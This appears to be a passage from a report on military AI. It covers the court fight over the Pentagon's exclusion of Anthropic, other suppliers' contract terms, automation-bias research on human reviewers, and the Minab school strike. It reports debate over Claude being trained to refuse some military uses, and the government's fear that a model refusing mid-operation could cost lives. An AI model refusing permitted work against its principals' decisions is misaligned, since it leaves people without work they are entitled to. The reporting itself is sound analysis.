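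The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled two to one for the government on September 25. It applied 41 U.S.C. § 4713, a section of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act that covers manipulation by "any person". Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude's operation when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. According to RedState, he accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but held that the law doesn't require a bad motive. The majority found it reasonable to fear that lives could be lost if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, according to the law firm Steptoe's analysis, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought this law, too, required malice.

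The judges also disagreed about what caused the designation. Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding and that the Department had kept working with it until the contract talks failed. "The nub of this dispute was contractual," he wrote, as quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). That timeline is good evidence against Lin's view, though it doesn't explain why the Department did more than end its contract. The government had argued that it would have assessed the same risk without the public statements. Lin replied that the Department had worked under the same restrictions for two years, and that its officials mentioned a supply-chain risk only after the dispute became public.

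The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority treated training as a possible constraint on operations even if the company can't access the model after deployment. Nearly every commercial model refuses some requests, such as those for instructions on making nerve gas. If training a model to refuse counts as manipulation, most suppliers probably meet that part of the definition, and whether they could be excluded would depend largely on which refusals the Secretary considers a threat.

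Neither court decided whether the two exclusions were wise, or held that the Department had to accept them. Lin wrote that the Department was free to choose another vendor. Anthropic agreed, and was contesting the penalty for refusing, not the loss of the contract. Its lawyer said at the appeal hearing in May that if the model didn't meet the government's needs, the government could choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

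### The position in late 2026

Lin's injunction blocks the § 3252 designation and the wider ban, but the exclusion under § 4713 remains in effect. According to Mondaq, contractors don't have to remove Anthropic's products from their work for the Department unless a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, was among those who supported the request. The government opposed it on November 18, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels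 Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, but based this on only three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive.

The government's conduct has not entirely matched its stated fears. In April, news reports in Lin's record indicated that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. In June the Department reaffirmed the designation, according to *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026). Agencies may have different needs, but the government gave Lin no evidence to explain why it would work this closely with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

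### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

Other suppliers accepted the Department's general condition, with varying qualifications. None has published a complete contract for classified work, so the comparison relies on excerpts and press reports from early 2026.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced its agreement within hours of the ban on Anthropic and published parts of it. The Department may use the models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said that it would run the models in the cloud, keep its own safety software in place and involve employees with security clearances. Those measures could matter more than the wording, because they might let the company notice a breach.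 In a leaked internal memorandum, which the California court quotes, Amodei called the agreed "safety layer" "safety theater". He was writing about a rival that had just taken his company's place, and outsiders can't test the safety layer to see who is right.

Google reportedly agreed in April to let the government use its AI for any lawful purpose. According to the reported text, the system is not intended for, and should not be used for, domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Saying that a system is not intended for a use is weaker than promising not to use it that way. The agreement also reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions and requires the company to adjust its safety filters at the government's request. xAI, Elon Musk's company, reportedly accepted all lawful uses in February, with no public exclusions.

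### Human control "where law or policy requires it"

A clause like OpenAI's is written to apply only where another rule already requires human control, so it forbids no use that was previously allowed. For autonomous weapons, those other rules require little.

The radar-hunting drone from the earlier sections shows how little a clause of this kind can restrict. Suppose its designers want a commercial language model to choose which radar to attack. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require anyone to approve each attack. If senior officials accept the decision to launch as sufficient human judgment, the model could pick targets for six hours without breaching the clause. Anthropic's exclusion would have ruled the drone out, whatever the officials thought.

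The clause could also weaken if the policy behind it changes. A contract that relied on "policy" in general would have lost whatever protection the 2024 framework gave it when Trump repealed that framework in June 2026. OpenAI responded to this objection that its agreement refers to current laws and policies, so later changes would not loosen it. The published excerpt cites the 2023 directive by date, but in a sentence about testing. The sentence about human control has no date, so a lawyer for the Department could argue that it refers to whatever policy is in force at the time.

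The clause might still be worth having. A breach of internal policy is normally a matter for the Department alone, but a breach of contract gives the supplier grounds to complain or leave. The clause also gives the supplier's staff a text to cite when something looks wrong. Both benefits depend on the supplier learning of the problem. A more useful clause would state the required control directly, for example that a named person must approve each target after seeing the evidence for it, and would still apply if the policy changed.

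Anthropic's exclusion also had a gap, because it covered weapons that act without a person but not decision-support software that recommends targets to a person. A reviewer could have approved one of Claude's suggestions every four seconds without violating it. Claude's use in the war with Iran, discussed below, was this kind of decision support.

### The supplier clauses of NSPM-11

Trump's June memorandum turned some of the Department's position into policy for all national security agencies. It bars companies from disabling or materially altering a system in service without the government's approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that show a pattern of conduct against the policy, though officials can grant waivers of up to a year.

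The rule against unapproved changes helps oversight in one respect, because testers and lawyers approve a particular version and reviewers learn how that version fails. If the supplier then changes it, the approval no longer covers what the crew is using. The rule also protects a unit that is relying on the software during an operation. The rule would have made little difference for Claude Gov, which Anthropic could not alter, but it matters for any model the supplier runs from its own cloud.

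Requiring approval before a supplier can switch off a feature can delay the response to a serious fault. Suppose engineers learn on a Friday night that their model has been confusing ambulances with troop carriers since a recent update. They can warn the Department, but they can't switch the feature off until someone approves. An agency could deal with this by naming an on-call official to receive such warnings and suspend the system within minutes.

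The rule on ending contracts is more open to abuse, because the agency decides what counts as a "pattern". A supplier that twice raises doubts about a use may worry that the agency will call this a pattern. But few people would object to dropping a company that really did interfere with systems in service. The waiver is sensible, since an agency that depends on one company may need months to replace it. The rule doesn't, on its face, forbid refusals that a supplier trains into a model before delivery, which the agency can find in testing before it decides whether to buy.

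### Who should set the limits

The government's best argument is about democracy. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off money for a war, but voters don't choose who runs a software company. If Anthropic can forbid a lawful use because it finds the law inadequate, another company can forbid one because it dislikes an ally or wants business in China. Another argument is that such limits endanger troops, because an officer can't rely on a tool that may not carry out a task in combat. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses".

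Supporters of supplier limits answer that a great deal is "lawful" when Congress hasn't acted. No statute yet requires human judgment in the use of autonomous weapons, and the Senate bill that would require it has not passed. Surveillance law also has gaps, which a later section explains. Supporters argue that a company declining to sell for these purposes isn't overruling Congress, because Congress hasn't decided the matter. They also consider this ordinary business practice, since a manufacturer can refuse to certify an engine for a use it considers unsafe.

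Amodei told Michael that his proposals came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". This is a strong argument for the limit on autonomous weapons, which depends on technical questions such as whether Claude can reliably tell a military radar from a weather radar. Claude's maker has probably seen more of its failures than anyone. The argument is much weaker for the limit on surveillance, because legislators and courts should decide how closely a government may watch its citizens, and an AI company has no special authority on that question. The technical argument should also stop applying if the model improves, and the company should be able to say what test result would lead it to drop the limit.

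Even on technical questions, the supplier knows only part of what matters, because it cannot see the prompts, operations or results on a classified network. The Department has this information but didn't train the model. That seems a better argument for sharing information than for giving either side the last word. The Department could require every supplier to list in writing the uses for which it considers its model unreliable, with the evidence. The officials who approve a system could then overrule the supplier, but they would have to record their reasons, and reviewers would receive the same list. Suppliers would be candid only if their answers could not count against them in the next contract, and some may doubt that after the treatment of Anthropic.

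Competition limits what any single company can achieve by refusing. Hegseth told Amodei on February 24 that he had many other vendors. The ban came three days later, and OpenAI announced its deal within hours. A supplier's refusal can delay a use, make it more expensive and draw public attention to it, but it can't prevent the use for long unless the other capable suppliers also refuse or the law forbids it.

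## Why reviewers accept wrong recommendations, and what reduces it

When a wrong recommendation gets past the tests and the supplier's limits, the reviewer is the last person who can stop it. In experiments, reviewers often accept wrong recommendations even when they could have spotted the mistake. They also reject sound advice, which can be just as deadly. Some remedies have worked in trials, but several take time that a targeting staff may not have. Explanations from the software have had mixed results.

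### Counting both kinds of mistake

As in testing, *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* is the share of those errors the reviewer catches, and *f* is the share of sound recommendations she rejects. Wrong approvals make up *e* × (1 − *c*) of all recommendations, and rejected sound targets make up (1 − *e*) × *f*. The table compares three invented reviewers who each receive 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong.

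| Reviewer | Errors caught | Sound advice rejected | Wrong targets approved | Sound targets lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 50% | 4% | 25 | 38 |
| Trusting | 10% | 2% | 45 | 19 |
| Suspicious | 80% | 40% | 10 | 380 |

The suspicious reviewer approves the fewest wrong targets, but whether she is the best reviewer depends on what the targets are. If they are houses, a wrong approval may kill a family, and many of the 380 strikes she rejects can wait for more evidence. Ignoring 380 targets would be a disaster if they were drones flying towards a base.

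Better software can make reviewers less careful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets, 5 percent of them wrong, and an attentive reviewer catches half of the errors and approves the other 25. Engineers then halve the error rate, but she gets so used to good advice that she catches only a tenth of the errors. She now approves 22 or 23 wrong targets, so most of the improvement is lost.

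### The aircraft-identification experiments

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), by Michael Horowitz, the former official who revised Directive 3000.09, and Kahn, reports the main experiment on a national-security task. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They practised five times with feedback, then did ten harder rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to decide. In most rounds they gave an answer, received a recommendation and could then change their answer.

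The researchers varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right. That made eight conditions, plus a control in which participants got no advice.

Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice, and more often when the aircraft was harder to see. After advice from an AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI may therefore make people more willing to rely on it.

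But changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake, because half of the advice was right. Participants also got only 53 percent of the practice rounds right, which is close to chance, and a person who is guessing may be right to follow a well-tested system. The experiment is therefore better evidence of when people defer to AI than of how often they defer wrongly.

Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring how often people defer to wrong advice. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. They looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer in about 8 percent of cases and the civilians in about 18 percent, after adjustment for differences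 between the groups. The cadets also switched almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians switched at nearly the same rate for both.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that military training caused the difference. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and the civilians had done the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 percent right in practice, compared with 52 percent for the civilians. Kahn and colleagues still found a gap after adjusting for practice scores and AI background, but they don't claim to have shown its cause. A cadet taking a 12-minute survey is also in a very different position from an officer in the tenth hour of a shift.

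The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, but the true rate of unjustified rejection is probably much lower. The number of rounds in the calculation is close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, which suggests that the calculation includes rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. If so, a cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept her answer was counted as having rejected correct advice.

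### Drone operators, doctors and radiologists

Participants in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* had to tell enemy combatants from civilians in a simulated drone operation. They made a choice, heard a robot's unreliable advice and then chose again. Their first choices were right about 70 percent of the time and their final choices about 50 percent, no better than chance, according to *Study*, UC Merced's summary of the research. The researchers had shown them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and interviews suggested that they took the decisions seriously.

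Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, tested whether doctors would follow a language model's mistakes. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and gave each of them 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients. The doctors could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

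In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors given sound recommendations scored 85 percent on average, and those given a set that included flawed ones scored 73 percent, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. Because only half of that set contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large.

Reviewers with expertise in the task are somewhat less likely to accept wrong recommendations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of the mammograms correctly when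 the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80 percent to 20 percent.

Not every study finds that people copy AI output. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, researchers could not tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the researchers did not plant errors to test whether the doctors would catch them.

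This evidence is only indirect where targeting is concerned. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks. They also tend to be short, so they can miss changes in people's habits. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research in which judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk-scoring tool's recommendations and later drifted back towards their old decisions. The error rates in these trials are also unrealistically high, but the results don't necessarily exaggerate the problem, because people reviewing a system that is wrong once in a hundred cases have even less reason to expect a mistake.

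### The Patriot and the Vincennes

The Patriot air-defence system can engage aircraft and missiles by itself while an operator watches, or it can identify threats and wait for the operator to fire. According to Breaking Defense, its crews launched missiles 11 times during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Two of those launches hit allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from Georgetown University's CSET, describes how the army had prepared its Patriot crews to trust the system. Official guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, because an incoming ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Training relied more on rote drills than on judgment, and crews remembered the Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. In some of the 2003 incidents, the system was not in automatic mode, and a person confirmed the engagement after it misidentified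 an aircraft. John Hawley, an army psychologist who worked with the Patriot for 35 years, concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". The Defense Science Board also blamed the displays and software in its review, so the crews' trust was only part of the cause.

On July 3, 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, made nearly the opposite mistake. They shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. The crew may have misread the system more than they distrusted it. Crew members reported that the plane was descending towards them when the ship's data showed it climbing, and they had to work out the change in height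 from the displays.

Reviewers need to know when a system is likely to be wrong. General advice to be sceptical could turn the trusting reviewer in the table into the suspicious one. An order to question the computer more might have saved the airmen in 2003, but it wouldn't have helped the passengers in 1988, whose lives depended on the crew believing correct data.

### Training on known failures

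The cadets' results suggest that military education helps, but the Pakistani doctors had 20 hours of training and still followed bad advice. That trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped without being enough. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. A targeting officer probably needs more specific training, such as reviewing fifty real images in which her own system mistook a bus for a missile launcher, mixed with fifty in which it was right.

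In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast imaging simulation, doctors with more training had far lower odds of automation bias (odds ratio 0.09). The study had only 20 trainee radiologists, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, but its direction agrees with the mammogram experiment. Armies should therefore be cautious about replacing experienced image analysts with junior staff because software now does most of the analysis. Training also has the practical advantage of taking time before an operation rather than during it.

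### Showing uncertainty and giving reasons

A system can show how likely each recommendation is to be wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites studies in which this helped people recognise unreliable advice, made them think more carefully and reduced over-reliance.

A newer trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a version of the idea on 72 doctors with AI training. They used recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained serious planted errors. Some of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT is on a standard test, and a traffic-light signal for each case based on the average of ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations, though the benefit could plausibly be as small as 1.4 points or as large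 as 13.9.

This is probably the most promising remedy for busy reviewers, because a coloured light takes a second to read. But the doctors may have moved some of their trust from ChatGPT to the traffic light without examining the cases any more closely. A green light on a wrong target could make reviewers more likely to accept it. A confidence score of 90 percent is also useful only if about nine in ten recommendations with that score turn out to be correct where the unit is fighting.

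The evidence on explanations is much less encouraging. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports that they don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Software can give a fluent reason for a wrong answer. For example, it could label a bus as a launcher and correctly explain that the vehicle has the length and wheel spacing of one.

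The same article reports that people defer more when advice is harder to check. A useful explanation would therefore make checking easier, for example by showing the original image, the date it was taken and the feature the software relied on. It could also state what would make the recommendation wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compares explanations of a model's verdict with explanations of its uncertainty. Explanations of uncertainty seem better suited to a reviewer whose job is to find mistakes.

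### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

In the aircraft and drone experiments, participants committed to an answer before seeing the software's recommendation, and many still abandoned correct answers. Deciding first therefore doesn't eliminate the problem, but it may still reduce it, since the experiments had no comparison group that saw the recommendation first.

Having reviewers make their own judgment before they see the software's also takes a lot of time. If software has searched 10,000 images and found 40 possible launchers, nobody can examine all 10,000 unaided first. A headquarters could ask reviewers to judge the 40 images without seeing the label or the confidence score, but reviewers would still know that the software had selected those images. Most units could more realistically do this with a sample, or only for strikes that could kill many civilians. Comparing reviewers'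 first and final answers would also show how often they abandon a correct judgment after seeing the software's.

### Independent sources and second reviewers

A reviewer can check a recommendation against other evidence, provided that evidence is independent. Ray Ramos, a former Ranger platoon leader, describes in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026) how radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that enemy fighters were close during a battle in Afghanistan in 2009. He authorised his men to fire, but they fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. The intercepts had probably led everyone to expect the enemy, so the other reports may have added less evidence than they seemed to.

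A second AI system can act as a partly independent check. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors, and all of them together found 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from a paper. Similarly, if a targeting file omits the fact that a clinic has moved into the building, another program reading the same file is unlikely to detect the omission. Someone has to look at the building again, which may take hours.

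A second human reviewer helps most when she works alone. Suppose two reviewers each perform like the attentive one in the table, make their mistakes independently and must both approve a strike. Wrong approvals fall from 25 to about 12, but the number of sound targets lost rises from 38 to about 74. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a blurred image can fool both reviewers, and smaller still if the second knows that a colonel has already said yes. Using two reviewers also takes up to twice as much staff time. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so that study doesn't show how much sound work several AI checkers would reject.

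### Limits on workload, and planted errors

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* claims that requiring approval of every item leads to rubber-stamping when volume is high. This is plausible, but it is asserted without a trial of workload limits. Limiting reviewers' workloads would also take more time than any other remedy. If each decision needs ten minutes, 1,000 decisions a day need 167 hours of work, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts who do nothing else. A commander with five reviewers would have to limit decisions to about 240 a day or give each one less attention. The publication suggests a sensible compromise of individual approval for the most serious cases and lighter supervision for the rest.

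Planted errors can keep reviewers alert and show how many mistakes they catch. Airports similarly add pictures of weapons to X-rays of luggage. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a paper on AI in science, proposes a procedure that a targeting staff could adapt. An expert works out the right answer without the AI and keeps a verified copy, then changes one detail and checks whether the reviewer finds it. A headquarters would also have to ensure that a planted target could never be passed on for a strike. Planting a few errors in each shift takes little time, but reviewers who expect traps everywhere may reject too much, so the score should also count whether they accept sound recommendations.

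Nobody has shown that planted errors make targeting staff more accurate. Invented errors may also differ from those the software actually makes, so an agency should use past errors from its own system where it can. But unlike the other remedies, planting errors would let the agency check whether any of the remedies is working.

### Whether a required check can do harm

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people often can't do the checking such policies expect of them, in which case the requirement makes a faulty system look acceptable without improving it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) similarly criticizes "fictional human oversight", in which a reviewer has a place in the procedure but no real power over the outcome.

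The Military Times opinion article *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a radiotherapy machine that often stopped with badly explained error messages. Operators had to press P to proceed. Because the messages rarely meant anything, operators learned to ignore them and got used to restarting the machine dozens or even hundreds of times a day. When it really malfunctioned, one operator restarted it several times and gave a patient repeated overdoses.

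The trusting reviewer in the table shows how the same thing could happen in targeting. She removes five of the software's 50 errors and rejects 19 sound targets. Her government can truthfully say that an officer approved every strike, which may persuade a parliament to accept software it would otherwise have refused. In that case the check has done harm, even though it removed a few errors.

The main reply is that people also make terrible mistakes without AI. Ramos had good radios, air support and elite soldiers, and he still got it wrong. He thinks software that pointed out contradictions between his sources might have changed the outcome, but he wants a person to make the final decision. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI support made accurate decisions much more likely, while incorrect support made them less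 likely than with no AI.

The reply answers anyone who wants to ban the software because its reviewers are fallible, but it doesn't answer Green. People can make mistakes on their own and still be unable to correct a machine. To find out whether they can, an agency has to compare three results on the same cases: people alone, the software alone, and people reviewing the software. The trial of the Pakistani doctors compared good advice with bad advice, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better without AI.

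Green's objection is therefore strong against a check that nobody has tested, but weaker against one with a measured benefit. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends testing whether reviewers have the power to judge independently, including whether their organisation protects them when they reject a recommendation. If a test shows that reviewers catch almost none of a system's errors, the agency could take Hawley's conclusion literally and treat the system as fully automated. In the United States, targeting software at a headquarters would then need the kind of senior review that Directive 3000.09 requires for autonomous weapons.

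## Approving a strike that software has recommended

An officer who reviews a recommended strike joins near the end of the targeting cycle, which runs from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. By then, other people and programs have already classified the target, and she may see only their conclusions. On the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces using AI hit more than 1,000 targets. The main US targeting database still listed one of them, a girls' school in the city of Minab, as a military facility.

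### Nine steps from detection to assessment

The main American program for this work is Palantir's Maven Smart System. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. Maven combines more than 150 data inputs, according to *Minab School Strike*, The Free Press Journal's summary of a Bloomberg investigation. In a Palantir video from March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed Maven identifying possible targets and moving them into a "workflow" for military leaders. He said staff used to do this in eight or nine systems, ABC 17 News reports.

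Suppose a military database lists a warehouse near an enemy port as a drone storage site, but the enemy moved out three years ago and a furniture maker now uses it. The table shows what happens to the warehouse at each step of the cycle, though in practice some steps overlap.

| Step | What Maven does | What a person does | How the old entry survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Picks out lorries and unusual activity in images | Decides whether the site deserves a closer look | Deliveries of timber look like military deliveries |
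| Identification | Combines the images with other records | Decides what the building is | The analyst accepts the database label |
| Nomination | Helps rank the site and passes it to leaders | Proposes a strike and explains its military value | The proposal includes the label but not its date |
| No-strike check | Not publicly described | Compares the site with lists of schools, hospitals and other protected places | Nobody has put a furniture workshop on a list |
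| Estimate of civilian harm | Not publicly described | Estimates how many civilians the weapon could kill | The estimate includes the neighbours but treats the workers as soldiers |
| Legal advice | Not publicly described | Advises whether the strike would be lawful | The lawyer works from the same file |
| Approval | Helps choose the weapon | Approves, rejects or delays | The commander sees that every check came back clear |
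| Strike | Not publicly described | Fires, and cancels if something looks wrong | A crew firing a cruise missile from far away never sees the building |
| Assessment | Not publicly described | Judges the damage and looks for civilian deaths | Analysts record a destroyed drone store |

The US Army's targeting manual keeps commanders as the final approval authority, according to Global Security Review. The commander in this example has several favourable results, but nearly all of them depend on one database entry. If five independent checks each had an even chance of catching an error in that entry, all five would miss it only about 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03). If all five rely on the entry being correct, none of them will catch the error. Somebody has to look at different evidence, such as last week's photograph of people carrying chairs out of the building.

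### How much time each target gets

At 15 minutes each, a thousand targets take 250 hours to review. To finish in 24 hours, a headquarters needs 11 reviewers working at all times, or about 33 people on eight-hour shifts. At 20 seconds each, one person could review all the targets in under six hours. The last column of the table is a rough estimate of what a reviewer could do in the time allowed.

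| Time per target | Total for 1,000 targets | Reviewers at work around the clock | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | Fewer than one | Whether the file contains a named target, a location and a confidence score |
| 86 seconds | 24 hours | 1 | The same, plus one question to an analyst or lawyer |
| 15 minutes | 250 hours | 10 to 11 | The dates of the records, a recent image if one is available, protected sites nearby and the assumptions behind the harm estimate |
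| 2 hours | 2,000 hours | 83 to 84 | The same, plus other databases and a call to the agency that maintains the record |

These figures assume one reviewer per target. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander each spend 15 minutes on each target, more than 31 people must be working at all times. Reviewers also spend time on targets they reject.

An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, describes a commander who has 90 seconds to decide whether to strike a target recommended by an ally's software. Her lawyer has 30 of those seconds. She asks him whether they are applying the ally's standard or Australia's, and asks the ally's intelligence staff a question she makes up on the spot. The strike goes well, but the article's point is that she had to invent the procedure during those 90 seconds because Australian doctrine had not yet set one.

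The pace on the day of the strikes doesn't show how long staff spent reviewing each target, because they can check a building long before a war starts. One person could do 250 hours of review in 30 days by working a little more than eight hours a day. But staff can't check a mobile rocket launcher a month ahead, and even a fixed target needs a final check before the strike, since a list that was right in January may be wrong by the end of February.

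AI could also shorten the preparation for a strike. The US military has long planned its daily air sorties on a 72-hour timeline, and CSET argues that decision-support software offers a chance to revisit it. A shorter timeline would let planners react faster, but it would also leave less time for someone to notice an outdated record.

### The first day of the Iran war

The campaign began on February 28, 2026. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that more than 1,000 targets were hit in the first 24 hours, and officials said the pace left less time to complete checks before approval. By March 11 the military's count was 5,500, an average of about 460 a day, which is less than half the first day's total.

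Accounts differ on what Anthropic's Claude did in the campaign, which began the day after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using the company's products. War on the Rocks describes Maven as "running" Claude and helping to generate and prioritise targets. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while NOTUS writes that it reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks. These claims differ even though the totals are similar, because forces may have rejected some of Claude's suggestions and struck targets it never suggested. It is also unclear whether Claude found new targets or mainly sorted and summarised those analysts already had. Sorting and summarising would be a much smaller role, though the order of a list still affects what a hurried commander looks at.

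On March 11 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said, "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". The same day, newspapers reported that an American missile had hit the school by mistake. Nothing published since suggests that a machine made the final decision at Minab.

### What is known about the Minab strike

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh school and its grounds on the first morning of the war. American press reports put the dead at more than 150, including at least 123 children; Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed. The building was once part of an adjacent compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Commercial satellite images show that by about 2017 the school had its own entrance and was walled off from the compound, and that by 2018 it had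 bright paintwork and a football pitch. Anyone can check those images, so the change of use is the best-established part of the story.

As of the latest available reports, the Pentagon had not published its findings. The main official conclusion comes from a UN fact-finding mission, which found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was directly responsible for the attack, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. The mission also found reasonable grounds to conclude that the attack was a war crime. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would require, and Washington has denied the claims.

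There is also good evidence that the military used outdated data. On March 11, The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary Pentagon finding that officers at Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Washington Post (2026) confirmed the general account with a US official and a person familiar with the targeting, and two sources told Reuters (2026) that the military may have used outdated data. All these sources were anonymous, and some may have spoken to more than one outlet, but later reporting has supported their accounts.

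Bloomberg's investigation, published in September and based on more than two dozen current and former officials, explains how the data stayed wrong. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. According to Zee News, analysts looked at the building again in later years, but nobody updated the database. The Free Press Journal reports that targeting officials relied on an image about seven years old that did not show the school. That is hard to reconcile with the commercial images, because the football pitch had already appeared by about 2019, when such an image would have been taken. The image may have been older than reported or too coarse, or the officials may not have recognised what it showed.

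Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* summarises a more serious claim that CNN made in July. The targeting systems carried warnings that some Iranian records were out of date and needed review, and three sources told CNN that senior commanders approved some of those strikes anyway. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this directly contributed to the strike on the school. US officials neither confirmed nor denied the account.

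If CNN's sources are right, the approvers didn't know the building was a school, but they had reason to doubt the record. Connecting the databases would have shown them the 2019 note, but commanders who were willing to ignore a warning could still have approved the strike. To prevent that, the military would need a rule that nobody can approve a flagged target until someone has checked it against new evidence.

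### Whether the software was at fault

There is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that sources blamed people. Officials familiar with the Pentagon inquiry later told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had trusted Maven too much and expected it to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. The accounts are compatible because relying too heavily on a program is a human mistake, though it can't happen without the program.

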